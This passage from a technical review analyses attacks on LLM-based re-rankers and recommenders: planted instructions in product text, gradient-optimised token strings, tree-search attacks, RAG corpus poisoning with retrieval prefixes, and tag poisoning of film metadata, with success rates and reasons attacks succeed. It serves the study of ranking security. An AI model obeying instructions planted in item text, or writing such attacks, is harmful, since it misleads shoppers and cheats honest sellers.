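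CORE writes its text for one query and one set of competing items, with repeated access to the re-ranker. A seller's single description would instead compete with different items for each user.

### Instructions inside the item's text

A language model reads the operator's instructions, the user's profile and the sellers' descriptions as one sequence of tokens. Labels such as "description" do not stop the model from following an instruction inside the labelled text. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to two failures. The model doesn't reliably separate documents from instructions, and it doesn't reliably follow the operator's instructions when others conflict with them.

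Two attacks, objective hijacking and criteria hijacking, add a marker to a passage, followed by an instruction that refers to the marker. Objective hijacking replaces the ranking task with the easier task of finding the marker. Criteria hijacking keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant. Criteria hijacking is the more practical threat because, unlike objective hijacking, it doesn't require the attacker to know what form of answer the re-ranker expects.

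Qian and colleagues used passages from TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, two web-search test collections in which people graded each passage's relevance. They tested pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking on up to 4,096 instances per condition. Each set or list had four passages. In each instance they altered a less relevant passage and checked whether the model then put it first. In listwise ranking on the 2019 collection, criteria hijacking succeeded 99.9% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini and 28.6% on the smaller Qwen3-8B.

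Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* and extended them to models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their success rates in the pairwise and setwise tests differed from the originals by less than six points on average. In the listwise test, they found an error in the original objective-hijacking prompt and left that condition out of most of their later analysis.

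They also added a test closer to a working search engine. BM25 retrieved candidate passages, the attacker altered every irrelevant one in the top 100, and a setwise re-ranker then sorted those 100. The table shows their results on the 2019 collection for criteria hijacking, with the attack text at the end of the passage. The first three columns give success rates, and the last two give nDCG@10 in the 100-passage test.

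| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise | nDCG, clean | nDCG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.3% | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.550 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% | 0.622 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% | 0.718 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 0.746 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 0.716 | 0.185 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3.9% | 0.4% | 17.2% | 0.233 | 0.232 |
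| Gemma-3-4B | 38.2% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.673 | 0.397 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% | 0.724 | 0.163 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% | 0.720 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.729 | 0.098 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 5.5% | 6.5% | no valid output | 0.660 | 0.655 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3.0% | 5.3% | no valid output | 0.695 | 0.693 |

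**Larger models tend to be more vulnerable.** In the setwise column, the success rate almost always rises with model size. The pairwise column is less regular, since the smallest Qwen3 model is far easier to hijack than the next two sizes up. Larger models may be better at following instructions, including planted ones, but neither study isolates this cause.

Qian and colleagues also got one contrary result. They took ten web searches, altered the page the model had ranked last in each, and ranked the pages again with eleven different prompts. The altered page moved by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.8 to 2.3 with Llama-3-70B. Ten searches is a small sample, and raw web pages are much longer than the passages in the main tests.

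Text length may itself affect how often attacks succeed. Yin and colleagues found the highest success rates on DBpedia, whose texts average 50 words, and suggest that an instruction stands out more in a short text. Attacks also succeeded less often on Touché-2020, where texts average 292 words, than on TREC-COVID, where they average 161. SciFact is an exception, since its texts are shorter than Touché-2020's but were harder to attack. If the explanation is right, short product descriptions are riskier than long ones.

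**Encoder-decoder models resist the attacks.** Flan-T5 reads the whole input with an encoder, in which each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, and then writes its answer with a separate decoder. The other models in the table are decoder-only, so each token can draw only on those before it. The attacks succeeded on average 3.2% of the time against Flan-T5-Large and 3.3% against Flan-T5-XL, compared with 70% against Qwen3-0.6B and 46% against Gemma-3-4B. Each average covers the same eight conditions, which combine both attacks, both positions in the passage, and pairwise and setwise ranking.

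Flan-T5-XL is also a good ranker, with a clean nDCG only 0.03 below that of Llama-3.3-70B. Gemma-3-1B's resistance means much less, because it ranks far worse than BM25 alone (clean nDCG of 0.233 against 0.506). Yin and colleagues credit Flan-T5's resistance to its reading text in both directions and to its training method, but the Flan-T5 models also differ from the others in age and training data, and no experiment separates these explanations. Flan-T5 also could not produce a valid listwise ranking, even from clean text. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, was no safer than an ordinary model of similar size (85% against 84%).

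**A high success rate does not always mean a large loss of nDCG.** Suppose a list has one relevant item, in first place, so nDCG is 1. If an altered item climbs from ninth place to second, nDCG stays at 1. If it takes first place, nDCG falls to 0.63, and if ten altered items fill the top ten, it falls to 0. The success rate also counts cases where one irrelevant passage overtakes another, which does not harm the user. Yin and colleagues report that DBpedia had higher success rates than the 2019 collection but smaller losses of nDCG, although they show this only in a chart.

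On the 2019 collection, the attacks lowered nDCG from 0.658 to 0.295, averaged over 15 models and all attack settings. That is worse than not re-ranking at all. However, the attacker in this test altered every irrelevant candidate, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge few real attackers could do. A seller who altered one item would do much less damage to the list as a whole, even if that item reached first place every time.

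The instruction's position in the text also matters. In 14 of the 15 models, instructions at the end of a passage lowered nDCG more than instructions at the start, by 0.11 on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, objective hijacking cut nDCG from 0.695 to 0.162 when the instruction was at the end and to 0.517 when it was at the start. Re-rankers that truncate long descriptions, like those of Lyu and Xia, would cut off an instruction at the end.

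### Token strings optimised against the model's weights

An attacker who can read a model's weights can let an algorithm write the text. The attacker picks the output they want, $z$, usually a ranking that opens with the target item's name, and the algorithm looks for the added text $y$ that makes this output most likely:

$$\min_y\ -\log p(z\mid \text{prompt containing } y)$$

If the model gives the desired opening a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9. At 50% it is 0.7.

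Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) applied this idea to product rankings in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. Their method, strategic text sequence (STS), uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, much as Zhong and colleagues did against retrievers, and produces unreadable strings. Researchers measure unreadability with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model.

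Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, tried to hide the attack by adding two terms to the objective:

$$E(y)=\lambda_1\big[-\log p(z\mid y)\big]+\lambda_2\,E_{\text{fluency}}(y)+\lambda_3\,M(y)$$

The second term is lower for text that is more natural by a language model's measure, and $M$ measures the text's overlap with a list of suspicious words, such as "recommend". The weights were 50, 1 and 5. The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, which would reward those words, but describes it as a penalty. StealthRank starts from text written by an LLM and gives every token a score at each position. It adjusts these scores along the gradient for 2,000 steps, adding random noise to escape poor solutions, and then selects the highest-scoring tokens.

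Tang and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of eight or ten products. On Llama-3.1-8B with ten products, StealthRank brought the target to an average rank of 1.46, compared with 3.50 for STS. The average perplexity was 76 for StealthRank and 2,449 for STS.

The same paper shows how pushing for natural wording affects the results. In a test on coffee machines, the full objective gave an average rank of 1.2, with suspicious words in 6% of texts. Raising the fluency weight gave an average rank of 1.1, but suspicious words appeared in 88% of texts. With a heavier penalty on those words, the average rank was 1.8 and perplexity rose from 72 to 115. The ranks differ little compared with the variation between runs, so the clearer trade-off is between fluency and avoiding suspicious words.

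Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, took a different approach with Rank Anything First, or RAF, which writes the text one token at a time. For each position it uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens, then computes two losses for each. $L_{\text{tar}}$ is lower when the model is more likely to name the target first, and $L_{\text{read}}$ is lower when the token reads naturally. RAF samples a token according to

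$$L=w_{\text{tar}}L_{\text{tar}}+w_{\text{read}}L_{\text{read}},\qquad w_{\text{read}}=\beta\,\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many next words are plausible. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $H_{\max}$ is 11.8. With $\beta$ = 2, the readability weight is 1.66 when the sentence nearly determines the next word and $H$ is only 2, but it drops to 0.64 when $H$ is 8. RAF thus favours the attack where an unexpected word would look least odd.

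Natural wording helped RAF. On Llama-3.1-8B, the target's average rank was 3.69 with both losses and 5.01 without the readability loss. Xing and colleagues report that the search rarely settled on a token when the readability loss was removed. With only the readability loss, the average rank was 5.81. An item placed at random among ten would average 5.5, so the added length alone did not help.

The optimised texts often end up using the other two methods, because the algorithm keeps whatever raises the probability of the desired output. One RAF text uses ordinary persuasion, claiming that a novel won a major literary prize, though the objective doesn't require the claim to be true. A StealthRank text reproduced in a later benchmark is garbled but ends in a direct instruction to the re-ranker.

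A seller cannot read a closed model's weights, but can optimise text against an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. One version of CORE does this by giving Llama-3.1-8B a few examples of the closed model's rankings to imitate, then optimising a 20-token string against it. In the beauty category, these strings moved the last-ranked item to first place on GPT-4o in 37% of cases, less than half the rate for reviews. Their perplexity was between 1,000 and 2,000, compared with about 30 for ordinary listings.

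### Fifteen methods under one test

StealthRank's results have not held up well in later tests. Tang and colleagues, who developed it, reported an average rank of 1.46 for target items on Llama-3.1-8B, across one dataset of books, cameras and coffee machines. Xing and colleagues ran it on the same dataset and model, with shuffled lists and a limit of 30 tokens, and got average ranks between 5.20 and 7.34 in the three categories. They say the earlier evaluations always placed the target last in the input list. Tang and colleagues say they placed it last only while optimising the text, and tested it at random positions.

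Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested how much the evaluation itself matters by scoring the same StealthRank texts twice. They measured the gain as

$$\frac{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

where $r$ is the item's rank and $L$ the length of the list, so a move from seventh to fourth among ten items scores 0.33. Under StealthRank's own script the average gain was 0.25. Under the benchmark's script it was 0.05. The first script used an outdated chat format for Llama, laid out the products differently and worded the query differently, while the second also took the median rank over ten shuffled orders. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

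They then compared 15 methods with one prompt on 83 lists of seven to ten items, making each of the 729 items the target in turn. The average item starts in the middle of its list, so even a perfect attack would score only about 0.5. The table gives results on Llama-3.1-8B. The perplexity ratio is the edited text's perplexity divided by the original's, so a value below 1 means that the edited text is more predictable.

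| Method | Attacker's access | Gain | Moved to first place | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 targets only) | Weights | 0.013 | 0% | 8.97 |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 6% | 1.56 |
| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 10% | 4.32 |
| Persuasive text from one LLM call | None | 0.053 | 7% | 0.69 |
| TAP | Re-ranker's output | 0.179 | 24% | 0.77 |
| Rewrite in several styles at once | None | 0.125 | 22% | 0.43 |
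| Added quotations | None | 0.105 | 15% | 0.70 |
| Added statistics | None | 0.090 | 10% | 0.83 |
| Authoritative tone | None | 0.083 | 9% | 0.86 |

TAP, or "tree of attacks with pruning", has an LLM propose several texts, tries each on the re-ranker, and develops the best ones further. Its gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places in a list of ten. TAP had one advantage in this comparison, because it searched with the same prompt that the benchmark used for scoring. The gradient methods had access to the model's weights but not that prompt, as is probably usual for an attacker when the target platform runs an open model. They might do better if they knew the prompt, and one of them, RAF, reached 0.18 on one of the five datasets.

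The strongest methods in this table also produce the most predictable text, so a seller can write naturally without weakening the attack. Plain rewriting beat most of the gradient attacks even though it needs no knowledge of the re-ranker, which suggests that persuasive content transfers to an unfamiliar prompt better than optimised tokens do.

The size of the gains depended heavily on the re-ranker. Rewriting in several styles gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, where no method gained more than 0.099. Nimase and colleagues also scored the texts with a cross-encoder, a smaller model that rates each item separately against the query. Adding quotations raised an item's ranking on every LLM but lowered it by 0.103 on the cross-encoder. The largest gain on the cross-encoder, 0.288, came from adding a summary that restated the product type.

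### The item's place in the prompt

An item's starting position affects how much its text can raise its rank. In the rerun of CORE by Yu and colleagues, the unedited last item reached the top three for 16.5% of queries, compared with 30% expected by chance. Part of that shortfall arises because search engines tend to put less relevant items last. But language models also favour some positions in the prompt regardless of the items' content, so good text in an unfavourable position may have to overcome both the item's lower relevance and the model's position bias.

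A planted instruction could be strongest in the last item, where an honest description is weakest, if Yin and colleagues are right that decoder-only models give too much weight to recent text. The last item's text is closest to the point where the model begins its answer. Their experiments do not directly test whether an instruction is strongest there, because they moved the instruction within a passage and shuffled the passages. Nimase and colleagues take the median over ten orders, which cancels the effect of position without measuring it.

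If a recommender lists candidates in retrieval order, an edit that lowers an item's cosine score can move the item further down the prompt. This can hurt its final ranking even if it stays on the candidate list.

### How old are the tested models?

Most of this evidence comes from older models. *GEO-BENCH* used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024. CORE's four models and GPT-4.1-mini are also well behind GPT-6-Sol, which Lyu and Xia used for re-ranking. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable comes mainly from tests of open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and developers may since have trained their models to ignore instructions in documents. The trend therefore needs to be tested on current systems before it is applied to them.

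The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.1, in its November 2025 version. Xing and colleagues gave it RAF texts optimised on Llama-3.1-8B for a list of cameras. The target's average rank was 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected by chance, whereas on Llama it had been 3.37. They describe this as partial effectiveness, but without a run on unedited text for comparison, the result is no evidence that the attack worked. It is also weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 would respond to planted instructions, or to text refined using its own answers. CORE and TAP need only a model's output, so researchers could run both on any current model they can query.

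## Does text written to sway the re-ranker survive retrieval?

Persuasive text usually survives retrieval, while direct instructions to the model often do not. An altered item has to get through every stage, so its chance of reaching the final recommendations is a product:

$$P(S_g=1)=P(S_r=1)\times P(E_\rho=1\mid S_r=1)\times P(S_g=1\mid E_\rho=1)$$

The first factor is the chance that an item survives retrieval. The second is the chance that the re-ranker then places it high enough for the final model to read, and the third is the chance that the final model then recommends it. If the re-ranker produces the list that users see, only the first two factors apply.

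Suppose a tent seller is choosing between two additions to a listing, an instruction to the model and a persuasive story.

| Added text | Survives retrieval | Ranked high, if retrieved | Recommended, if ranked high | Success if retrieval is skipped | Success end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Story | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

A frozen-context test in effect sets the retrieval survival rate to 1, which makes the instruction look a third better than the story. When retrieval is included, the instruction does much worse than the story and would need a survival rate of 0.71 to match it.

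The example assumes that an item does equally well at the re-ranker whether retrieval selected it or a researcher inserted it. In practice, retrieval also changes the item's position in the prompt, so the second factor has to be measured in an end-to-end test.

### Seven attacks through the whole pipeline

Yin and colleagues tested this in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026). They used Amazon ESCI, a product-search collection in which people labelled each product as an exact match for the query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. They drew 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense encoder, BGE-large. Qwen3-8B did the listwise re-ranking, which cut ten products to five, and then chose the final three.

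The main targets were products that the re-ranker placed tenth before any edit. Only five products reach the final prompt, so an unedited target would never have been among them, and every end-to-end success is due to the edit. The frozen-context test kept the edited product in tenth place on the candidate list and ran only the later stages. The end-to-end test re-indexed the edited product and ran every stage.

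The seven attacks were TAP, the two versions of CORE, Qian and colleagues' criteria-hijacking instruction, and three gradient-based methods. The table gives percentages of queries, first for BM25 and then for the dense encoder.

| Text added | Survived retrieval | Reached the re-ranker's top five | Recommended | Recommended in the frozen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 91.0 / 98.5 | 62.5 / 72.5 | 48.0 / 59.0 | 44.5 / 54.5 |
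| CORE, review | 89.5 / 95.0 | 61.0 / 61.5 | 46.5 / 47.0 | 51.5 / 58.5 |
| TAP | 89.5 / 87.0 | 40.5 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 41.0 | 57.0 / 56.5 |
| Direct instruction | 50.5 / 68.0 | 15.5 / 25.5 | 12.0 / 17.5 | 41.0 / 46.0 |
| RAF | 78.0 / 75.5 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| StealthRank | 74.0 / 79.5 | 3.0 / 6.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 2.5 |
| STS | 66.5 / 76.0 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 0.5 |

Averaged over all attacks and both retrievers, 79.9% of altered products survived retrieval. Products altered with direct instructions survived least often. In the frozen test with BM25, the instruction raised 146 of the 200 targets. In the end-to-end test, it raised 48, left 53 in tenth place and caused 99 to drop off the candidate list. Yin and colleagues attribute this to dilution.

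Losing targets at retrieval explains only part of the instruction's failure. In the frozen test, 65.0% of the BM25 targets reached the re-ranker's top five. End to end, only 31% of the targets that survived retrieval did, which is 15.5% of all targets. At the frozen rate, about 33% of all targets would have reached the top five. One likely reason for the gap is that the frozen test always put the altered product last in the re-ranker's prompt, where an instruction works well.

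Retrieval can't explain why the gradient-based attacks failed. Yin and colleagues report that these attacks "collapse below 2%" end to end, although RAF reached 2.5% with BM25. But none of them got above 2.5% in the frozen test either, which skipped retrieval. Yin and colleagues had optimised the strings on Qwen3-8B itself, which should have favoured them. The same methods also did poorly in *GEO-BENCH*, which skipped retrieval too.

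CORE's reasoning text did slightly better end to end than in the frozen test, by 3.5 points with BM25 and 4.5 with the dense encoder. Yin and colleagues explain that the examples given to the LLM that writes this text lead it to repeat the shopper's query several times, which raises the text's retrieval score. With 200 queries, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the gain could be chance, but there is clearly no large loss.

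Skipping retrieval also explains little of the gap between these results and CORE's original figures. Jin and colleagues reported that their better text brought the target into the top three 86.6% of the time. In Yin and colleagues' pipeline, the review version did so 55% of the time in the frozen test and 47% end to end. Adding retrieval accounts for only about eight of the 40 points between 86.6% and 47%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the language model and the extra stage after re-ranking.

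For products that started sixth, just outside the final model's input, average success across the seven attacks was about 33% in both the frozen and end-to-end tests. In the end-to-end test, success fell from 45% to 29% for direct instructions, but rose from 58% to 66% for reviews and from 56% to 70% for reasoning text. Frozen tests therefore overstate attacks that weaken a listing's match with the query, and they can understate attacks that improve it.

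### How re-ranking and position change an attack's success

Re-ranking often helps the attacker. In another frozen test, Yin and colleagues gave the final model ten products, with the altered one in tenth place, then repeated the test with a re-ranker reordering the products before the model saw them. Re-ranking raised average success by 16.5 points. The gradient-based attacks gained 4.5 points, while the four attacks written in natural language gained 25.5 because the re-ranker moved their products towards the front.

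Passing on only the top five products reduced the attacks' gains by 4.6 points on average. TAP's gain fell by 17.0 points because the re-ranker often ranked its products sixth to tenth. The direct instruction's gain fell by only 0.5 points because it usually either moved the product into the top five or had no effect.

These two attacks work best at different stages, so a test of one stage alone would misidentify the stronger attack at the other. When Yin and colleagues put the altered product tenth and skipped the re-ranker, the final model recommended TAP's products 77.5% of the time and the direct instruction's 11.0%. The direct instruction did better with the re-ranker, which placed 66.2% of its products in the top three, compared with 57.8% of TAP's. One likely reason is that the instruction redefines relevance, which is not quite the criterion in the final prompt.

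Yin and colleagues also tested the effect of position directly by swapping each altered product between sixth and tenth place in the prompt, leaving the other eight products where they were. The table shows results for the products that originally ranked tenth.

| Text added | In re-ranker's top three, from 6th | From 10th | Recommended by final model, from 6th | From 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
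| Direct instruction | 31.2% | 66.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| CORE, review | 43.5% | 61.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% |
| CORE, reasoning | 42.8% | 58.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 40.0% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 77.5% |

Altered products did better at the re-ranker when they appeared near the end of its prompt, but did better at the final model when they appeared earlier. Moving the instruction from sixth to tenth place more than doubled its success at the re-ranker. This supports the idea that a planted command is most effective close to the point where the model starts its answer. It also helps explain why instructions did so well in the frozen test, which always put the altered product tenth.

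The swap covered only two positions, so it doesn't show how an edited product would fare in the first one on the list. Yin and colleagues also give no figures for unedited products in the same two positions. The model may prefer whichever product comes last, edited or not.

### Two conditions on one text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) had described the tension between the stages two years earlier, for question answering. It considers an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then inserts texts into the collection that a RAG system searches. Each text must meet a retrieval condition, which is that it ranks among the $k$ texts closest to the question, and a generation condition, which is that the language model gives the false answer when it reads that text alone.

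The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is very easy to retrieve but gives the model no reason to answer falsely. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts:

$$P=S\oplus I$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining the two parts. $I$ is the part meant to sway the model, and $S$ is the part meant to get the text retrieved. The attacker writes $I$ first, by asking an LLM for about 30 words that support the false answer. The attacker then checks whether a model that reads $I$ gives that answer, and tries again if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average. An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question itself as $S$. One who can read the retriever's weights optimises $S$ to maximise the similarity between the whole text, $S\oplus I$, and the question.

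The test used Natural Questions, with five texts inserted and five retrieved per question. The retriever was Contriever and the language model was Google's PaLM 2.

| Inserted text | Inserted texts retrieved | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Gradient text optimised for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Gradient text optimised for the language model | 0% | 2% |
| The false paragraph alone ($I$) | 48% | 69% |
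| The question and the false paragraph ($S\oplus I$) | 96% | 97% |

Texts that met only one condition failed, except the false paragraphs. These succeeded more often than they were retrieved because the attacker had five tries per question, while a seller with one listing has only one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the retriever found 99% of the false paragraphs without an added question, and the model gave the false answer every time. The conditions hardly conflict when the persuasive text is already on topic, which is also why CORE's text survives retrieval so well.

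Later work dealt with several weaknesses of the two-part text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) starts from a single text that joins the question, the correct answer and the false one. Such a text does not work for other questions that rely on the same fact, so the paper's attack uses an LLM to write false background knowledge instead.

Splitting a text into parts also gives an attack a new way to fail. Many systems cut long documents into chunks before embedding them, and *Neural Exec* (2024) counted an injection as successful only if the whole planted text reached the model. An attack could fail because a cut went through the planted text or separated it from the ordinary wording meant to attract the retriever. Smaller chunks made this separation more likely.

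*Joint-GCG* (2025) optimises a single text using gradients from both the retriever and the language model. This prevents a change that helps at one stage from doing unnoticed harm at the other. It beat methods that optimise mainly against the language model, but the attacker needs the weights of both models.

### Adding a part that guarantees retrieval

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can cheaply make the part of a text that gets it retrieved, without access to any model's weights. They needed only an encoder's public interface, which returns the embedding of any text sent to it. They put a short prefix before a fixed instruction and searched for the prefix tokens that brought the whole text's embedding closest to that of one query.

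Their search begins by treating every token as equally likely at each position in the prefix. It samples 5,000 prefixes, embeds each one together with the instruction, and keeps the 20% that score best. It then raises the probability of the tokens that these prefixes contain:

$$p_i^{(t+1)}(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{(t)}(v)+\alpha\,\hat p_i(v)$$

Here $p_i^{(t)}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ in round $t$, $\hat p_i(v)$ is the token's share among the best prefixes, and $\alpha$ is 0.55. A token that starts with a probability of one in 50,000 and appears in 2% of the best prefixes rises to 1.1%. After 30 rounds, or 150,000 embeddings, the attacker uses the best prefix found. The search cost about $0.21 per query with OpenAI's small encoder.

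Chang and colleagues inserted one text per query into 11 search collections and checked whether it reached the top five. The instruction alone never did, but adding a prefix of five to ten tokens made success nearly perfect on seven collections. Two harder collections needed prefixes of about 15 tokens to pass 80% success. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but strong competition made the attack harder, as it does for a seller in a crowded genre. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best honest document averaged 0.75 similarity to the query when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

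These prefixes also transferred better between encoders than the texts earlier studies generated using gradients, though unevenly. On a collection of financial questions, prefixes made with OpenAI's encoder reached the top five 74% of the time on average across the encoders tested, but prefixes made with the smallest Qwen3 encoder reached the top five only 10% of the time on OpenAI's encoder.

Bare instructions never survived retrieval for Chang and colleagues, but half or more did in Yin and colleagues' product test. The difference is that Chang and colleagues inserted a new document containing only the instruction, whereas Yin and colleagues appended theirs to a real listing that already ranked in the top ten for the query. A seller also starts with a real listing. Its honest description already serves as $S$, so the seller has to add the instruction without spoiling it.

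### Would the result hold in other recommenders?

None of the seven attacks in the product test was designed for retrieval, so the poor survival of direct instructions may reflect a careless attack more than a limit on what is possible. If every altered listing had survived retrieval and the other two factors had stayed the same, the product formula gives a rough estimate that the instruction would have succeeded 24% of the time with BM25 and 26% with the dense encoder, up from 12.0% and 17.5%. Both rates are still well below CORE's, because Qwen3-8B often ignored the instruction. The pipelines of Chang and colleagues had no re-ranker, so they don't show how an optimised prefix would affect the second factor.

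A larger model could matter more. In their earlier study of rankers, Yin and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction took first place in 38% of short lists on Qwen3-8B but 97% on Qwen3-14B. If 97% of surviving instructions reached the top five, with the other two factors unchanged, success would rise to about 38% with BM25 and 45% with the dense encoder. Direct instructions would then nearly match CORE's reviews, despite surviving retrieval poorly. This estimate extrapolates from lists of four passages to lists of ten products, and newer models may be better at ignoring instructions in item text. Still, the order of the attacks in the product test depends partly on the one small open model used.

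That choice also favoured CORE because the same model, Qwen3-8B, wrote its texts, gave it feedback, and then served as both the re-ranker and the final model that the attack had to sway. A seller would usually have to write text for a model they can query only through the shop, if at all.

This pipeline keeps only ten candidates, so an edit that moves a product from eighth to fourteenth removes it. The same product would stay on the list of 50 that Tourani and colleagues used for films, so retrieval would filter out fewer attacks with a list that long. But attacks may be harder in real shops, which, as Yin and colleagues point out, also use ratings, reviews and sales history that a seller can't easily forge in a description.

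Search differs most from personalised recommendation in having a typed query, and both CORE and the prefix search need to know that query in advance. Small changes to its wording reduce retrieval only to a limited extent. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase their target questions, the share of inserted texts retrieved fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO. But two users' viewing histories differ far more than two phrasings of one question, so this result may not carry over to recommenders.

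## What happens when metadata is poisoned in a personalised recommender?

Editing film metadata changes personalised recommendations, but often not in the direction the attacker wanted. Most of the direct evidence comes from one research group, Nazary and colleagues in Bari, Italy. *Poison-RAG* (January 2025) altered films' tags, and *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks* (May 2025) rewrote their descriptions. Both studies used MovieLens and ran retrieval and LLM re-ranking. Unlike in the product-search tests, the attacker had no typed query to copy, because the system matched films against each user's viewing history.

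### Swapping tags between popular and obscure films

*Poison-RAG* covers 365 users, 3,079 films and 16,823 ratings. The attack gives popular films tags typical of long-tail films, and gives long-tail films tags typical of popular ones.

It chooses them using the score described earlier, which combines how typical a tag is of the opposite popularity class with how well the tag fits the film. A tag equally common in both classes scores 0, however well it fits.

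The local version of the attack builds a separate pool of tags for each film, taken from similar films in other popularity classes. In the global version, all films in a class share one pool, taken from the whole opposite class.

The table gives hit rates for each class of film before and after the LLM re-ranked the candidates. The attacker wants hit rates to fall for popular films and rise for long-tail films.

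| Films | Stage | No edit | Local, 1 tag | Local, 5 tags | Global, 1 tag | Global, 5 tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Before re-ranking | 0.3229 | 0.3021 | 0.2812 | 0.4010 | 0.4375 |
| Popular | After | 0.2708 | 0.2552 | 0.2395 | 0.3593 | 0.3802 |
| Mid-tail | Before re-ranking | 0.2753 | 0.3202 | 0.3146 | 0.2472 | 0.2135 |
| Mid-tail | After | 0.2360 | 0.2584 | 0.2528 | 0.1966 | 0.1685 |
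| Long-tail | Before re-ranking | 0.0909 | 0.0455 | 0.0455 | 0.0303 | 0.0455 |
| Long-tail | After | 0.0758 | 0.0303 | 0.0303 | 0.0303 | 0.0455 |

Local edits demoted popular films slightly. Changing one tag cut their hit rate by about 6% both before and after re-ranking, so the re-ranker neither reversed the drop nor made it much worse. The rates for popular films match whole-number counts out of 192, which would make the first drop a fall from 62 hits to 58. Even if those four losses were the only changes, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight. Changing five tags removed eight hits before re-ranking and six after, which is harder to attribute to chance.

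The attempt to promote long-tail items failed. The long-tail hit rate fell under every edit, although the counts are tiny (apparently six hits out of 66 before the attack and three after). Nazary and colleagues write that most settings failed to increase long-tail coverage substantially, but in their results it fell in all 24.

Under local edits, mid-tail films gained instead, even though the attack did not target them. They probably gained because they ranked next when popular films dropped off the lists.

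The design of the attack may have made promotion harder. User profiles are averages of mostly popular films, so if the system rebuilt them after the edits, they would have taken on long-tail vocabulary while the long-tail films lost it. *Poison-RAG* does not say whether the system rebuilt the profiles. A seller who edits a single film would not cause this problem, so the experiment doesn't show that such a seller would fail.

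The same mechanism could explain why global edits backfired and lifted popular films. Giving many popular films the same tags makes them more alike, so a user who has watched some of them becomes a better match for the rest. Suppose two popular films have embeddings at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If shared tags pointing in a third direction, at right angles to both, make up 30% of each film's new embedding, the cosine rises to 0.16. Nazary and colleagues did not test this explanation.

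### Does LLM-written metadata protect films?

Most films had no tags, so Nazary and colleagues filled the gaps with LLM-generated text and ran the attack again. They call the added text a partial defence, mainly because the hit rate for mid-tail films held steady or rose under attack (for example, from 0.3483 to 0.3652), although the attack did not target those films.

The attacked films did worse with generated metadata. One local tag edit cut the hit rate of popular films from 0.3750 to 0.1979 before re-ranking, and from 0.3594 to 0.1719 after. The drop before re-ranking is about 34 hits, compared with four without generated text. The hit rate of long-tail films after re-ranking fell from 0.0909 to 0.0303.

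*Poison-RAG* obscures this result in its discussion by presenting the small drop, from 0.3229 to 0.3021, as the result with generated metadata. Its results table lists that drop under the original data. The discussion is also wrong about popularity lift, which is higher when recommendations favour popular films. With generated metadata, global edits lowered it from 1.36 to between 0.95 and 1.20 for profiles that favour recent ratings, but *Poison-RAG* states that they again raised it.

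These results contradict the claim that generated text is a defence, but they don't establish that it makes attacks easier. Altering one tag cut popularity lift from 1.36 to 0.93, and altering five cut it to 0.94. Before re-ranking, the hit rate of popular films fell much less with five altered tags (to 0.3073) than with one (to 0.1979). If the altered tags caused the drop, altering more of them should do more harm. The attacked runs may have differed from the baseline in some other way, such as how much of the generated description went into the embedding.

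### Rewriting film descriptions

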